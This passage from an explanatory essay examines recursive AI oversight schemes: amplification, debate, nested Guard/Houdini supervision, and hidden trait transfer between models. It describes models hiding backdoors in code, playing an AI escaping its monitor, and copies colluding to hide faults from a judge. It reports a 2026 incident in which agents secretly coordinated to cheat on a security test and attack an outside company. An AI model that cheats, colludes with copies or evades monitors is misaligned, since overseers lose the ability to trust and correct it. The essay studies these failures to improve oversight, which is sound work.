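People don't always judge easy tasks well, though. GPT-4o learned to flatter its users partly from their feedback on everyday conversation. Developers today would also naturally start with a language model trained on a vast amount of text, rather than a random model. Such a language model already knows more than its overseer about many subjects. People can check its answers to easy questions, but they learn little from this about how it would use abilities they haven't tested.

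In 2018 the AI alignment research institute MIRI published Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's approach, together with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky argued that a model able to imitate a thinking person faithfully would have to be more capable than the person, because it would need all of the person's abilities in addition to its own. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. On this view, a learner good enough for the first round is already dangerous, and nobody has yet made it trustworthy.

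Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible. He hopes to train imitators that make plenty of mistakes but aren't working towards a harmful goal. A weak code reviewer, for example, may overlook half the faults in a program without deliberately choosing which ones. Later rounds have to make up for its incompetence, but it isn't treacherous.

Developers could also start with an older, weaker model. They would have a better chance of judging it correctly, but would need more rounds, or larger steps between rounds, to reach the same final ability. Chains in which each model labels data for a larger one depend most on a good start, because people supply only the first labels. In iterated amplification, a person can still take part in later rounds and correct some earlier mistakes.

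### Trustworthy parts and untrustworthy wholes

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system made of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy as a whole. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for turning one set of Chinese characters into another. The room seems to people outside to understand Chinese, although the person inside has no idea what any message means. If a message is a restaurant order, the person can't apply their own taste in food to it, because they don't know it is an order.

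Good intentions might fail to carry over for the same reason. Helpers who each work for a day, and know only their own subquestion, might together produce something that none of them understands. In Yudkowsky's example, helpers who start the day knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it, invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them could tell whether the method was being put to good or bad use. Current language models already know calculus, which weakens this example, but the objection still applies to anything the best single helper can't understand. A tree of helpers might assemble a new encryption scheme from a thousand steps that each look sensible, without any of them noticing that the finished scheme has a back door.

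Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that good parts always make a good whole. He thinks systems become harmful because something inside them searches for results by the wrong standard. He wants to build weak agents that don't search this way, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a search, and repeat the process.

He accepts that well-meaning agents could still set up a dangerous search by accident. If they combined proposals by keeping whichever one won the most approval from the members of the tree, the tree would be searching for proposals that win approval, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful search like that to find ways of manipulating the members. The two disagree mainly about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without starting such a search. Christiano hoped to settle the question by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions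 differed. Ought's experiments with people came close to such a test but were too small to provide an answer.

Yudkowsky also sees a limit on what the process can learn. A network might play Go somewhat better when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 repetitions, run that one for longer still, and so on. If nobody ever scores a game, the networks can only approach whatever moves the original would eventually have settled on, which may not be good ones. Amplification likewise has no outside score. Christiano agreed that it can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. That seems reasonable for many factual questions, but less so for moral and political ones that people have argued about for centuries.

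Iterated amplification depends most on this premise, because the learner trains on the team's combined answer. In recursive reward modelling, the team only has to judge a result, although the overseer must still combine many reports. Debate is meant to work without trustworthy helpers. It needs an honest debater to beat a dishonest one, and obfuscated arguments are the best-known reason that might not happen.

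### What training passes on

A learner can end up with the wrong aim even when its training signal is perfect, like the robot that learned to head for the top right corner of the maze. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent trained on and the reward it seems to pursue. The gap can have more ordinary causes, such as rewards that were too rare, training that stopped too early or an agent that never tried the best behaviour. Testing often exposes an agent that does its task badly, but it is much less likely to expose one that does the task well and does something else too.

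Yudkowsky illustrates the second kind with a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Developers can easily check that it solves them and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, which nobody would notice by looking at the solved cubes. It is much harder to write a score that rewards solving cubes and doing nothing else than one that just rewards solving them.

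Christiano's remedy has two parts. In the first, *informed oversight*, an overseer smarter than the learner inspects how the learner arrived at an action, so that the overseer can recognise harmful side effects. To make this possible, he suggests that the learner share parameters with a model that explains what the learner is doing. In the second, developers would look for situations in which the learner is especially likely to behave badly, or try to understand its workings well enough to rule such situations out. Random tests are not enough, because a million of them have only about a 10% chance of catching a learner that misbehaves on one input in ten million.

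Christiano expects the induction to provide an overseer smarter than the learner. Amp(Mₖ) has help from the trustworthy model Mₖ, and a learner that only imitates Amp(Mₖ) shouldn't become more capable than it. A learner that maximises a score might, because it can find methods the overseer doesn't know. Recursive reward modelling therefore depends more on inspection than amplification by imitation does. Market making probably depends on inspection most, since its argument for honest predictions requires both models to consider only the next step, and their outputs alone can't establish that.

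Current inspection methods fall well short of what this would take. For example, Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the company later found in its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Christiano considered both parts of his remedy hard problems, and wrote that if either were proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

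Recursive supervision trains models on data that related models have helped to produce, and this data can pass on traits that are not visible in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named *subliminal learning*. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining answers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

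An overseer could read every line of such data and see nothing wrong. Suppose Mₖ has a slight tendency to excuse security faults. If that kind of trait passes between models the way a love of cats does, Mₖ₊₁ could pick it up from Mₖ's answers about history or cooking, even if the overseer removed every answer about security.

Comparisons between answers can also pass on traits. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a method that filters general preference data, keeping only the pairs in which a biased model favours the preferred answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. Training on these pairs passes on the bias. A developer who uses helpers only to choose between answers therefore may not be safe from the effect.

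In models that outsiders can study closely, however, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 lists of numbers for each test and mostly trained with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their most favourable run with one standard set-up, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers left out the opening instructions used in the student's training, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. Very small and very large add-ons weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

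Cloud and colleagues found a stronger and more consistent effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that traits also pass between models that handle both images and text, and that the transfer strengthens with more data from the teacher. Many rounds of recursive training could involve a lot of such data.

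According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. When they do, a small change that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's tends to bring its other behaviour closer too. In amplification, the helper is a copy of the learner, so it could meet this condition. An unrelated helper would not, but later work has found biases passing between different families of model, apparently through the meaning of the text.

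In most of these experiments, the teacher had been instructed to have a harmless preference. The results are a good reason to test each new learner for its helper's known faults, but they are only weak evidence that recursive training would spread a hidden aim.

### How errors add up

Suppose each round has a 2% chance of producing an untrustworthy model, whatever happened in other rounds, and that nobody repairs a failure later. The chance of completing 20 rounds without a failure is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. By round 35 it falls below half. For a 95% chance of completing 20 rounds without a failure, developers would have to reduce the risk per round to about 0.26%.

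Real errors come in degrees, and a round can shrink or enlarge the errors it starts with. Let e be the error in the current model, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worthless), and let e′ be the error in the next model. A simple formula for the process is

e′ = r × e + 0.02

Each round multiplies the previous model's error by a factor r, which can be greater than 1, and adds 0.02 of new error. If the first model is perfect, the error develops as follows.

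| r | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 14 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Settles at 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | Settles at 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Grows by 0.02 a round |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.52 | Above 1 | Passes the end of the scale in round 14 |

When r is below 1, the error settles at 0.02 / (1 − r). When r is above 1, more careful work in each round only delays the collapse. At r = 1.2, halving the new error in each round to 0.01 would delay it from round 14 to round 17.

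The 40,000-line code change shows how r could exceed 1. Suppose the permission checker overlooks 5% of missing permission checks, all of them in background jobs. The code-writing agent loses marks for leaving out any permission check except these. If permission checks make programs slower or harder to write, the agent may learn to leave them out of every background job. The checker's 5% miss rate would then lead to a fault in nearly every program the agent writes.

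Other errors shrink because the learner fits a common pattern to thousands of examples. Random mistakes in the training answers therefore tend to cancel out, unlike mistakes that all go in the same direction, such as the one about background jobs. This cancelling is one reason a strong model can become more accurate than the weak model that labelled its data.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow or shrink. They suggest that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for and counteract mistakes, might keep errors down, but ensembles take a lot of compute. Yudkowsky describes an early idea of Christiano's to use a million different predictors in the hope that at least one would be honest. Christiano has since become pessimistic about large ensembles, and thinks that even a method that made AI ten times slower would be "almost totally doomed".

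The experimental evidence so far is mixed. In the 2018 card-shuffling task, an answer about 32 shuffles depended on two correct answers about 16. If training had removed no mistakes, an error rate of 1% would have roughly doubled at each level and reached about 27% after five. The model learned the task anyway, so training must have kept errors down, but it could also use look-ups that were always right. RecurSE, in which a judge learned from a copy of itself, had no such source of correct answers, and its overall accuracy eventually declined.

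An outside measure of error can make a great difference. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati describe a method for restraining an agent while it acts. Several overseers score each action the agent could take, and the agent chooses the one with the highest value of

agent's own score − λ × total difference between the overseers' scores for this action and for a safe default

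The default might be to do nothing. After every step, the system updates λ, which controls how cautious the agent is:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here loss can be 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, α is the share of bad outcomes that people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.02, one bad outcome raises λ by as much as 49 good ones lower it. If λ becomes large enough, the agent always chooses the default, so the long-run rate of bad outcomes can't stay above 2%.

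This guarantee depends on two things that recursive supervision often lacks. First, someone has to recognise bad outcomes, but overseers use helpers because they can't always recognise them. Second, there must be a safe default, and the only obvious one for a training run is not to train the next model.

Schemes with many generations or deep trees depend most on errors staying bounded. They include iterated amplification, long chains of labels, and plans in which each generation of models does the alignment research for the next. A debate can use the same two models throughout, in which case a mistaken verdict affects later debates only through training.

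### Many small steps or a few large ones

Small steps keep the learner close to its supervisor, but each step is another chance to fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this tradeoff. They call the supervising model the Guard and the model that tries to defeat supervision the Houdini, and rate both with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. If their scores at a game are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

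p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

In nested oversight, a trusted Guard supervises a stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies this formula to a final model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, on the simplifying assumption that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability.

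| Guard's advantage when both models are equally able | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If supervising and escaping supervision are equally hard for models of equal ability, small steps lower the chance of success. They help only if supervising is easier, and even then too many steps lower the chance. The induction therefore needs both small gaps and the assumption that checking is easier than doing, which much of recursive supervision relies on.

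To see who has the advantage in practice, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two models that defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides the outcome.

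The researchers compared models' skill in each role with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
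| Debate | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding them from the Guard.

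The study is much better evidence about how the number of steps affects the risk than about how large the risk is, and its figures are not forecasts. It tested single steps and multiplied the results, but a failure at one step might make later failures more or less likely. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. The calculation also treats one lost game as final, although developers might notice the problem and retrain the model. Finally, it assumes that a model that loses as the Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard, which depends on what training passes on.

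### Shared mistakes

Suppose a learner makes 50 mistakes in a code change, and a helper normally overlooks 5% of mistakes. If the helper's oversights are unrelated to the learner's mistakes, it will miss two or three. If it has the same blind spots as the learner, it could miss all 50. Adding two more helpers would bring the number missed close to zero in the first case, but if they also shared the learner's blind spots, all 50 mistakes could still go unnoticed.

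Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Simply counting agreements would be misleading. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, allows for this:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

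If the two models agree on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and the probability each model assigned to each option.

Researchers divided 130 language models into five bands by accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

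Similarity also affected how models judged each other. Nine models marked written answers from a range of others without seeing the correct answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

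In weak-to-strong training across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, however, the strong model improved more when its mistakes were less like its supervisor's. This was partly because the weak model sometimes had information that the strong one lacked. The supervisor answered some questions correctly that the strong model missed even when trained on correct answers. When trained on the supervisor's answers instead, the strong model got 42% of those questions right.

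These results are correlations, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities. The questions also mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to find faults in long pieces of work. Still, the results weaken the case for schemes in which a model judges itself or a closely related model, such as self-critique and RecurSE. Mistakes that both models share are less of a problem in prover-verifier games, because known answers can reveal them.

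Developers also face a conflict between two remedies. Informed oversight may work best when the helper shares parameters with the learner, but to have different blind spots, the helper should be as unlike the learner as possible. Developers could use a related model to explain how the learner works and an unrelated one to check its results, if they had an unrelated model that was capable and trustworthy enough. People can also catch some of the errors that models miss.

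### Cooperation between models

Similar models can fail together by accident, but they could also cooperate against the overseer. Debate depends most on the assumption that they won't, because the opponent's objections are the judge's main protection. The rules discourage cooperation. If two equally strong debaters agreed not to expose each other's lies, each would win about half the time, and either could win more often by breaking the agreement, so training should undermine it.

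This works only if each debater is trying to beat the other. Two copies of a model that shared the goal of getting an unsafe code change accepted could argue at length about trivial faults and never mention the serious one. Engels and colleagues excluded this possibility from their debate experiments by assuming that the debaters were true opponents.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on a large scale without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents working in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a security test. About 700 joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. Some agents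 ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. This is worrying for debate, whose incentives assume that each model puts its own result first.

Most of the activity came from a single model, so this was largely cooperation between copies. Self-play debate and amplification also use copies. But the agents here had similar tasks and a shared interest in cheating, and Greenblatt describes no agent whose job was to check the others. The agents also rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The incident shows that separate environments and scores don't guarantee independence, but it doesn't show whether a model assigned to check its own copy would cover for it. Developers could test that by planting a fault in one copy's work and comparing how often other copies and unrelated models report it.
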